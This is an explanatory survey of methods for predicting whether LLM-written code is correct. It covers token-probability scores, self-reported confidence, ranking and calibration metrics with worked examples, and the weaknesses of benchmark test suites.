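# Predicting whether LLM-generated code is correct: functional equivalence, token probabilities and self-reported confidence

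## What a confidence score for generated code must do

A confidence score for generated code is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a program written by a large language model is to do its task. These models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and source code. They write programs from plain-language descriptions, and their incorrect programs often look as tidy as their correct ones. Research on these scores is part of uncertainty quantification, a field that has so far dealt mostly with errors in prose.

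*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of code that reads well but is wrong. The task is to return the largest negative and smallest positive integers in a list, with None in place of either one that is missing. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, split the list into negatives and positives, replaced an empty group with None, and then took the maximum of the negatives. If the list has no negative numbers, the last line tries to take the maximum of None, which raises an error in Python. The program works on any list that has both kinds of number, but the twelve tests supplied with the problem expose the mistake.

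Outside a benchmark, there may be no trusted tests, or no safe place to run them. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) lists private databases and missing dependencies among the obstacles, along with agents that execute their own code with little or no human review. It defines the task as taking a prompt *x* and a program *y* and computing a score *s(y)* between 0 and 1 that separates correct programs from incorrect ones, without using test cases or running any code. Other researchers allow methods that run the code but need no trusted tests.

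The score must support a decision about what to do with the code. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) set a threshold τ for text responses and treat those that score below it as suspected errors. For code, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, suggest a quick review for high scores, a careful review for middling scores, and rejection or a new prompt for low scores.

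### How a generator writes code, and what a scorer can see

The generator, the model that writes the code, produces it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a given prompt always yields the same program. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different programs.

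A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. If the generator gives token *i* the probability $p_i$, a temperature *T* changes it to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1, the token probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

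Every score starts from one program, the original response, which is usually generated by greedy decoding. Spiess and colleagues chose temperature zero because busy developers typically look at only the first suggestion. Many scores also need *m* more programs from the same prompt, called the samples. These scores assume that a generator is more likely to be right when its programs behave the same way than when their behavior varies.

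Which confidence scores can be used depends on how much access the model's owner gives. Comparing samples with one another requires only text, as does verbalized confidence, where the model states in words or numbers how likely its code is to be right. Token-probability scores and P(True) require access to token probabilities. P(True) asks the model whether its code is correct and records the probability of the token "True". Other scores use the network's internal states, the activations that pass between its layers. Reading these generally requires the model's weights, which are not available to people who use a closed model through an API.

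Some writers call any method "black-box" if it does not use the network's internals, which includes methods that use token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan reserve the term for methods that use only the text of the responses, and call token-probability methods "white-box". Their narrower definition is more useful because many interfaces for querying language models do not return token probabilities. Anyone who can send a prompt and read the reply can compute a score that is black-box in this sense.

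### What counts as correct

To test a confidence score, researchers need programs already marked right or wrong. Early work compared the text of a generated program with a reference solution, which penalizes differences that don't affect correctness. Spiess and colleagues studied single-line completions from real Python projects and found that about half of the GPT-3.5 completions that passed all the tests did not match the original line.

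The usual standard is functional correctness, which in practice means passing a held-out test suite. For HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) states that a solution is correct only if it passes every hidden test. A program that fails one test out of hundreds is therefore incorrect.

Tests can reject correct code and accept wrong code, and the second error is worse. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added roughly 764 automatically generated inputs per problem to HumanEval and found a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, shows that the score of every model it plots, including strong reasoning models, falls as the number of test cases grows. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that,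 on 300 randomly chosen problems, an average of 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed all the original tests. Generated tests reduced that to 2.11%.

Tests on contest websites, which thousands of competitors have exercised, are more reliable but still miss bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used coding agents to write new tests for problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and found 589 buggy submissions that the official tests had accepted, or 2.9% of the accepted submissions it audited. This is the share of accepted programs that are bad, whereas the 8.27% is the share of bad programs that are accepted, so the two figures are not directly comparable. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from larger, open-source projects, has a further weakness because it runs only the test files that the official fix modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved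 Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a patch can break.

Tests also reject correct code. *GVS5H* (2026) found that LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of contest problems, requires a program's output to match one stored string exactly, even on some problems that have several valid answers. Other tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with the code unchanged. In Spiess and colleagues' line-completion data, 6.89% of the completions that exactly matched the original line still failed at least one test, for reasons including network conditions and execution order.

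Published results for a confidence score measure how well it predicts whether code passes a particular test suite. If the suite is good, passing it is close to being correct. Test suites have no exact general substitute, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way.

### Ranking: AUROC

The commonest measure of a score is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading: take one correct and one incorrect program at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score. With $n_+$ correct programs and $n_-$ incorrect ones,

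$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The half credit for ties matters more than it may seem, because some scores take few distinct values. The share of ten samples that behave like the original response, for example, can only be one of eleven numbers.

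Suppose three correct programs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each correct program with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct program scores higher in every pair except the one with scores 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The same five programs show how a weak test suite can distort the measurement. Suppose the program at 0.4 contains a bug that the tests missed. Its true label is "wrong", which leaves two correct programs at 0.9 and 0.8 and three wrong ones at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. All six pairs are then in order, so the bad label had lowered the measured fraction of correctly ordered pairs by 0.17. Label errors can also make a score look better than it is, if the wrong programs that pass the tests are the same ones that receive high confidence.

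### Calibration: ECE, Brier score and skill

AUROC looks only at order. Somebody who wants to read a score of 0.8 as "right four times in five" needs calibration, the match between the score and the observed share of correct programs. Perfect calibration means that, for every value *p*,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p$$

Weather forecasters have long used this idea. When they forecast a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time.

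The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from that ideal. It sorts the *N* programs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ by score, and in each bin takes the gap between the share of correct programs and the average score, then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}(B_k) - \text{mean score}(B_k)\,\big|$$

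Splitting the scale at 0.5 puts the five programs into two bins. The lower bin holds 0.4 (correct) and 0.3 (wrong), with a mean score of 0.35 and half of the programs correct, a gap of 0.15. The upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean score of 0.8 and two thirds correct, a gap of about 0.13. The average gap, weighted by the number of programs in each bin, is the expected calibration error (ECE), here 0.14. With ten bins instead of two, each program has its own bin and the ECE rises to 0.38. Five programs are too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of bins also changes the result on real data.

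The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between the score and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the five programs give 0.198. Whether that is good depends on how often the generator is right in the first place. If the base rate of correct programs is *r*, a lazy forecaster who answers *r* every time gets a Brier score of *r*(1 − *r*). The skill score measures improvement over that forecaster:

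$$\text{Skill} = \frac{r(1-r) - B}{r(1-r)}$$

Here *r* is 0.6, a forecaster who always quotes the base rate gets 0.24, and the skill score is 0.175. A perfect score has skill 1, and anything below zero is worse than quoting the base rate. Small positive values can still be useful. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service takes a skill score of 0.05 as its minimum for a good forecast.

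The lazy forecaster also shows why ECE should not be used alone. All of its scores fall into one bin, where the mean score equals the share of correct programs, so its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Scores can also rank programs well but be poorly calibrated. Halving the five scores gives 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2 for the correct programs and 0.35 and 0.15 for the wrong ones. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the average score is now 0.31 against a true rate of 0.6, the Brier score rises to 0.29 and the skill falls to about −0.21. A team that only wants to review the most doubtful tenth of its code can still use the halved scores, because it only needs the order. A team that estimates a bug costs ten times as much as a review should review whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%,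 and for that it needs scores that match the actual probability that the code is correct.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Platt scaling, the usual method, fits a logistic regression from the score to the outcome on programs with known labels. In the version that Spiess and colleagues use, the input is the logarithm of the score:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln s + b)}}$$

Platt scaling multiplies ln *s* by a fitted *a* and adds a fitted *b*. Halving every score subtracts a constant from ln *s*, which *b* can offset. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the programs does not change, so Platt scaling can improve calibration but not AUROC. It also needs labels, which users of these scores tend to lack.

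Rescaling can make an uninformative score look well calibrated, a problem Spiess and colleagues call bucket collapse. When a score has no relation to correctness, the best fit sets *a* near zero and moves every program's score to the base rate. The ECE is then close to zero, as it is for the lazy forecaster. Spiess and colleagues leave the ECE after scaling out of their tables wherever the skill score is below 0.05, and other papers could usefully do the same.

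### A common test bed in three languages

Measurements of these scores are hard to compare across studies, because the generators, problems and sampling settings differ. Bouchard and colleagues tested twelve scores under one set-up with five generators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. For each of 1,711 problems, every generator wrote one original response by greedy decoding, giving 8,555 programs to score, and ten samples at temperature 1. The team computed AUROC, ECE and Brier score separately for each of the fifteen pairs of generator and benchmark.

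| Benchmark | Language | Problems | Origin | A program is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Python | 1,055 | Contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces | it passes all tests |
| MultiPL-E | Java | 386 | Mostly Basic Python Problems, in translation | it passes all tests |
| LiveSQLBench | SQL (SQLite) | 270 | Questions about databases | its output agrees with that of a reference solution |

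*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to avoid contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. Each problem has a release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems released after it. The 2024 version had about 17 tests per problem. It used AtCoder's own hidden tests directly, but LeetCode's were not available, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote small programs to generate inputs. Both sources of tests matter for the correctness labels, given the results of the audit of AtCoder's suites.

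Bouchard and colleagues used 1,055 problems, the same number as in the full release that systems-analysis.ru describes as the latest, which covers May 2023 to April 2025. They therefore seem to have used the whole release, without selecting problems by date for each generator. Jain and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems released after its training cutoff. A generator that has memorized a solution will tend to write it with high token probabilities and repeat it across samples, which could make correctness easier to predict on old problems than on new ones.

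The Java problems were adapted from Python problems whose prompts included the same assertions later used to grade the model's code. Cassano and colleagues removed the assertions from the prompt, kept them as hidden tests, added a function signature, and wrote a small compiler to translate the signatures and tests into Java. This makes the evaluation fairer but the prompts vaguer. For example, one of the original problems asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array, but its assertions call the function with two extra numbers that the description never explains. Some Java programs that fail the tests may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear request.

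LiveSQLBench poses one question at a time, in a sandbox where the code can run. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), which builds on it, notes that LiveSQLBench covers the full range of SQL operations, including those that alter data or table structure. Agreement with a reference solution is a decent test, but a query with a faulty condition can still return the right rows if the database contains no row that the condition mishandles.

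One limitation of the design is that it has only one original response per problem, so AUROC compares only programs written for different problems. A score can therefore do well by tracking problem difficulty, even if it can't distinguish good from bad solutions to the same problem. Such a score may be enough for deciding what to review, but not for choosing the best of several candidate programs.

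Sample size is a second limit, mainly for SQL. With 270 SQL problems split evenly between right and wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03 by the usual approximation, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Bouchard and colleagues advise more caution with the SQL comparisons. They also devised three of the twelve scores, and those three use Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five generators, to judge whether two programs are equivalent.

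The five generators, all closed models from two companies, no longer rank near the top. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 96th, with a score of 67.67%, in the archived LiveCodeBench table from Vals AI, which publishes model leaderboards. Each problem in the test is a single request answered with a single program, so the test doesn't cover long projects with many files or agents that revise their code over many turns.

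## Scores from token probabilities

The confidence scores that require the least compute reduce the token probabilities from a single run to one number. They need no further samples or second model, because the LLM already computes a probability for every token it writes. The formulas differ in which value they take from each token position and how they combine those values.

All of these scores need token probabilities computed at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the chosen token would always have probability 1, so every program would get a perfect score. The generator can still pick its tokens greedily, as long as the scorer uses the temperature-1 probabilities.

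### Averages over the whole program

Suppose a program *y* has *L* tokens and the generator gave token *j* the probability $p_j$. The probability of the whole program is the product of these numbers, and it shrinks with every token. Fifty tokens at 0.99 give 0.61 and five hundred give 0.007, so ranking programs by the product would mostly rank them by length. Length-normalized sequence probability corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

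$$\text{LNSP}(y) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p_j\Big)$$

Both programs now score 0.99. Perplexity, a common measure in language modeling, is the reciprocal of this mean and so contains the same ranking.

The probability of the chosen token does not reveal how strong its rivals were. Probability margin uses the gap between the most likely token at each position, $p_{j,1}$, and the runner-up, $p_{j,2}$:

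$$\text{PM}(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\,(p_{j,1} - p_{j,2})$$

Entropy takes in all the candidates. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, the set of all tokens the generator can write, the entropy at position *j* is

$$H_j = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_j(v)\,\ln p_j(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. An interface may return only the few most likely candidates. Bouchard and colleagues therefore rescale the top *c* probabilities to sum to 1, compute their entropy $H_j^{(c)}$, and convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1 called token negentropy:

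$$\text{TN}_j = 1 - \frac{H_j^{(c)}}{\ln c}$$

Average token negentropy is the mean of $\text{TN}_j$ over the program. For three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the margin is 0.3. The entropy is 0.90 out of a possible 1.10, so the negentropy is $1 - 0.90/1.10 \approx 0.18$.

Margin and entropy can give opposite rankings of which position is more doubtful. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If one token has 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the margin rises to 0.49, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy rises to 2.65, which suggests less. In the Python results of Bouchard and colleagues, average negentropy ranked programs better than the margin for all five generators, although one might expect the margin to do better because an even split between two operators seems more dangerous than a wide choice of variable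 names.

### Dilution and the weakest tokens

One low-probability token has little effect on the average over a long program. Suppose program A has 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.30, and program B has fifty tokens at 0.96. The geometric mean is about 0.967 for A and 0.960 for B, so the average ranks A as more likely to be correct. The minimum is 0.30 for A and 0.96 for B, so ranking by the minimum puts B first.

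The dilution is worse in longer programs. With fifty tokens, the probability of the weak token in A would have to fall to about 0.21 before A's average fell below B's. If both programs had five hundred tokens, it would have to fall to about one in five million.

Whether the average or the weakest tokens rank programs better depends on how code fails. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues for the weakest tokens because of "token fragility". A wrong word in an essay usually leaves the meaning recoverable, but one flipped operator, off-by-one index or misspelled function name can break a whole program. If a loop should run while `i < n` and the generator writes `i <= n`, the program will read past the end of the list even if every other token is right. Correctness then depends on a few tokens, and an average gives them little weight because it also counts the many brackets, keywords and repeated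 names that almost any model gets right.

Two scores keep only the weakest position, the minimum token probability and the minimum token negentropy:

$$\text{MTP}(y) = \min_j\, p_j \qquad\qquad \text{MTN}(y) = \min_j\, \text{TN}_j$$

The minimum token probability can be low because of a harmless choice, such as whether to name a variable `result` or `output`. It also tends to fall as programs get longer. If each token independently had a 1% chance of falling below 0.3, a 50-token program would contain such a token 39% of the time, and a 200-token program 87% of the time.

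Top-K token entropy is a compromise. It averages the *K* largest entropies in the program, so that a single spike cannot decide the score alone:

$$U(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H_{(i)}, \qquad H_{(1)} \ge H_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge H_{(L)}$$

Here *K* is the number of positions in the program, while *c* above is the number of candidates at one position. Papers use *K* for both. *U* measures uncertainty, so a low value means high confidence. In *Code Is More Than Text*, AUROC rises as *K* goes from 1 to 5 and then levels off, and its main experiments use *K* = 5.

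One wrong token can break a program, but all these scores work only if the generator's uncertainty also tends to be high at that token. Whether it does has to be tested empirically.

### Averages and minima in tests

For closed models, the minimum score over tokens usually predicts correctness better than an average. Bouchard and colleagues found that minimum token negentropy had a higher AUROC than average token negentropy in 14 of the 15 pairs of generator and benchmark. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on SQL, where the average was higher by 0.007. Minimum token probability beat length-normalized sequence probability in 11 of the 15 pairs. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where length-normalized sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.580 and minimum token negentropy had 0.770.

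*Code Is More Than Text* tested five open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of Python problems: 1,000 introductory and 1,000 interview-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming-contest tasks, HumanEval, and 500 Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP). Each model wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding, and a program counted as correct if it passed the official hidden tests. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four sets. The last column shows the best of three baselines that draw several samples and compare them.

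| Generator | Mean entropy | Largest single entropy | Top-5 entropy | Best baseline that compares samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.689 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.669 |

Top-5 entropy beat mean entropy in all twenty pairings of model and problem set, which is good evidence that averaging discards information. The largest single entropy was no better than the mean for two of the five models, so the least certain token alone predicts correctness less reliably here than it did for the closed models.

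The paper gives most prominence to Qwen3-14B, where Top-5 entropy tied with the best sampling baseline and took 2.29 seconds per HumanEval problem instead of 7.10. For Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, however, Top-5 entropy was about 0.10 behind the best sampling baseline. It averaged 0.728 on Qwen3-14B and 0.599 on Qwen3-32B, so a team cannot assume that a score validated on one model will work on a larger model in the same family.

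The problem set matters as much as the model. On introductory APPS problems, the AUROC of Top-5 entropy ranged from 0.573 to 0.813 across the five generators, while on MBPP it was at most 0.616. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's AUROC of 0.466 on HumanEval is within one standard error of the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model failed only 31 of the 164 problems, which makes the standard error close to 0.06.

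The prompts asked for brief comments in the code, so code and comment tokens could be compared on Qwen3-14B. Top-5 entropy scored 0.716 on average over the code tokens alone and 0.375 over the comment tokens alone. A value below 0.5 means that uncertain comments tended to accompany correct programs, and reversing the sign would raise the comment score to 0.625. Using all the tokens gave 0.728, so the paper advises keeping the comments in. The gain of 0.012 over code tokens alone is small and comes from one model, so leaving the comments out would also be reasonable.

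*Code Is More Than Text* also combines Top-5 entropy, agreement between written plans, and a score from tests that the model generates. It tries the entropy score in four more languages.

### Certain of each token, wrong about the algorithm

An LLM can write fluent code for the wrong algorithm. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example from CodeLlama, an open model from Meta. The task requires a program to compare every pair of elements in a list. One solution does this and passes. Another fails because it compares only neighbors, so in the list 1, 9, 2 it never compares 1 with 2. The two programs have similar average token probabilities because the mistake in the second is not in any single token. A loop over neighbors is ordinary code, and each token in it follows naturally from the ones before.

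Rathnasuriya and Yang measured how common this is with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two benchmarks with stronger tests, and BigCodeBench, whose Python tasks rely heavily on software libraries. For each program they took the mean token probability and also the mean over the least certain tenth of its tokens. Four of their twelve pairs of model and benchmark show the range:

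| Generator and benchmark | All tokens: passing | All tokens: failing | Least certain tenth: passing | Least certain tenth: failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.619 | 0.559 |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.455 | 0.574 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.602 | 0.730 |

Among the least certain tokens, the first row has the largest gap in the expected direction, but that gap (0.06) is smaller than the spread within each group (0.10 or more). In the last two rows, failing programs had the higher probabilities. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of BigCodeBench programs with the highest average probability, none from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed. Both models solved under 9% of the benchmark, so some of the failures may be degenerate output, such as empty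 stubs or repeated lines, which a model can generate with very high probability. DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder, which solved over 20%, improved modestly with the same filter.

Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 scores from generated programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.70. They also tried six scores that use only the prompt. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the entropy of the first output token reached an AUROC of 0.700, higher than any score computed from its finished programs. Because this entropy is computed before the program is written, it can only reflect the problem, which suggests that token-probability scores predict correctness partly because they track how hard the problem is. The prompt-only scores were weaker for the other three models.

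Other results show the same trend but vary by setting. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) plots the uncertainty of correct and incorrect programs in sets of 164. In one set, with 85 correct and 79 incorrect, the two groups overlap heavily at low uncertainty. In another, with 139 correct and 25 incorrect, the correct programs cluster at low uncertainty, and the paper describes the score as good enough to guide self-correction.

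Many failures seem to involve more than one wrong token. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) gave a second model up to four attempts to repair each failing LiveCodeBench program with as few edits as possible. The counts imply that for both generators, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, only about a fifth of the failing programs passed after changes to three lines or fewer. The second model found no repair for about half of Qwen3-Coder's failures. The true share of small bugs is probably higher than a fifth, since the second model could miss an easy fix or rewrite more than it needed to.

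An experiment in *Code Is More Than Text* also supports this. A model turned the reference solutions to 100 MBPP problems into pseudo-code, and Qwen3-14B then wrote programs from it. The pass rate was 98%, against 54% when Qwen3-14B worked from the problem descriptions. Pseudo-code drawn from a correct solution also fills in whatever the description left vague, so the experiment does not separate bad planning from unclear requirements. Either way, the problem arises before any code is written, and Qwen3-14B rarely failed to turn a correct plan into working Python. That may help explain why Top-5 entropy did so poorly on MBPP.

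Further training can also raise a generator's certainty without improving the ranking. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base version of OpenCoder with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. The mean token probability of failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, that of passing programs rose by a similar amount, and the AUROC stayed near 0.5. Tuning DeepSeek-Coder also raised certainty on failing programs, but the AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. Because the effect of tuning varies, a score needs to be checked again after every model update.

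The raw scores are also poor estimates of the probability that a program is correct. CodeLlama's average token probability on MBPP+ is above 0.9, but fewer than half of its programs pass, which gives a Brier score of 0.459. Platt scaling lowers the Brier score to 0.248, but the skill score is only 0.001, almost no improvement over predicting the average pass rate for every program. Spiess and colleagues warned about this problem of bucket collapse.

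The network's internal states seem to contain more information about correctness than its output probabilities do. Klassert trained small classifiers on the states at a single token position and reached an AUROC of 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, but only 0.68 on BigCodeBench. In a further test, a classifier that used only the low-entropy tokens scored 0.896, and one that used only the high-entropy tokens scored 0.877. This seems to conflict with the idea that the most uncertain tokens matter most. However, it is weak evidence against Top-K entropy, because the classifiers used internal states instead of entropies, and because low-entropy tokens are far more numerous in code, which gave the first classifier more input. Such classifiers need labeled programs for training as well as access to the weights.

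### Generators that reason before they write

Many current models write out their reasoning before they produce code. This should make token probabilities less informative. If *x* is the prompt, *r* the reasoning and *y* the program, the chance of getting *y* is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The probabilities of the code tokens contain only the last factor, for the one *r* that the model wrote. Suppose the model's reasoning settles on sorting the list in 60% of runs and on comparing all pairs in the other 40%, and only one of these approaches is right. Once the reasoning states the approach, each code token has a probability of perhaps 0.99 in either case. A score computed only from the code tokens therefore misses the uncertainty about which approach to use.

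*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) describes the process similarly. Reasoning lengthens the text and adds commitments, and an uncertain early decision can spread through later steps into the code. Scoring the reasoning tokens as well might recover some of the lost information, but the score would then also reflect many choices of wording. The comment tokens of Qwen3-14B suggest that uncertainty in prose may not track errors in code.

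Published evidence on the code tokens themselves is indirect. *Code Is More Than Text* does not test the question, because its prompts contain an empty reasoning block that makes the model skip reasoning. The closest thing to a test comes from the results of Bouchard and colleagues, where two of the five generators, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason by default. On Python, length-normalized sequence probability scored 0.580 and 0.691 for these two models and 0.729 to 0.761 for the others. On SQL, it scored 0.529 and 0.554, against 0.646 to 0.678 for the others. Minimum token negentropy on Python hardly differed between the groups, at 0.77 for both reasoning models and 0.77 to 0.80 for the others.

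This would be expected if reasoning left most code tokens with probabilities near 1, whether the program was right or wrong, while a few low-probability tokens still carried some information about correctness. The pattern is only a hint, because the models also differ in many other ways, including size and training. A direct test would run the same model on the same problems with and without reasoning.

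### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Outside users largely cannot get token probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, requires requests to omit the settings for log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that effort level, so they cannot return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them, but only with reasoning turned off. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which have their own migration guide.

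The restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers receive: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

Access to token probabilities from Google's models has depended on the interface. Bouchard and colleagues obtained them from all three Gemini 2.5 models they used. But in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that a request for them from Gemini 2.0 Flash failed through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them. Developers who switch providers behind a common interface can therefore lose a score based on token probabilities without changing anything else.

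Top-K entropy in its original form requires the full distribution at every position, which anyone running an open-weight model can read. It can be approximated through an interface that returns only the top few candidates. Klassert found small but significant differences in token probabilities on the same text between vLLM and Transformers, two common programs for running language models. A score that takes the minimum over all positions depends on just one of them, so its threshold should be set with the same software that will produce the scores in use.

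## Asking the model whether its code is correct

Developers whose interface doesn't show token probabilities can still ask the model to rate its own program. This takes one short extra call and lets the model assess the finished program as a whole, which token-by-token scores don't allow. A model that rereads the CodeLlama program from the earlier example could in principle detect that the loop skips most of the pairs.

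### Two ways to ask

To get verbalized confidence, the scorer sends the model the problem and the program, asks how likely the program is to be correct, and turns the reply into a number between 0 and 1. Bouchard and colleagues give the model six options, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%). *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* asks for a number from 0 to 100 and tells the model to write nothing else.

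Models don't always reply in the requested format, so the scorer needs a rule for replies that don't. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* takes the last number in the reply, moves it into the valid range, and records a missing value if there is no number. Asking for the code and the confidence in a single reply takes one fewer call but seems less reliable. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of stated confidence in reasoning models, left out code because most of the models struggled to produce both together.

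A model can also be asked whether its code will be correct before it writes any. For command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) shows the model only the instructions, asks five times at temperature 1, and averages the answers. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) asks about each line of finished code, which could help a reviewer decide where to look.

To compute P(True), the scorer sends the model the problem, the program and a true-or-false question, such as whether the program passes all tests. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its answer, regardless of which word it then writes. This score is continuous, but it requires token probabilities, which many of the closed models discussed above don't provide. With text alone, a scorer could estimate the same probability by asking the question many times at temperature 1 and calculating the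 share of "True" replies, but this requires many more calls.

Some of the probability usually goes to other tokens, such as "true" in lower case or a blank. The normalized form ignores them:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If "True" has probability 0.45 and "False" has probability 0.15, the plain score is 0.45 and the normalized score is 0.75. The normalized score is never lower than the plain score, because it divides the plain score by the sum of the two probabilities, which is at most 1.

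*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* also gives the name P(True) to a very different quantity. It draws *K* programs from the same prompt, runs the tests on each one, and takes the share that pass:

$$P(\text{True} \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V(y_k)$$

Here $V(y_k)$ is 1 if program $y_k$ passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model doesn't judge the code in this multi-sample version, and the score requires trusted tests, which the other scores are meant to make unnecessary.

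### Early results with GPT-3.5 and Codex

P(True) and verbalized confidence both came from work on natural language. According to Spiess and colleagues, Kadavath and others had found in 2022 that large models could judge their own answers well, but had worked mostly on text and only with private models. Spiess and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B, an open model, on three kinds of coding task:

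- writing whole Python functions, for HumanEval and 880 MBPP problems
- completing one line in each of 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects
- repairing one-line bugs, with 120 from a collection called Defects4J and 3,000 from another called ManySStubs4J

The larger set of bugs has no tests, so a repair counted as correct only if it matched the original fix exactly.

The paper compares two kinds of confidence measure. "Intrinsic" measures use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens as it wrote the code, either averaged or multiplied together. "Reflective" measures come from a second prompt and include verbalized confidence and both self-judged forms of P(True).

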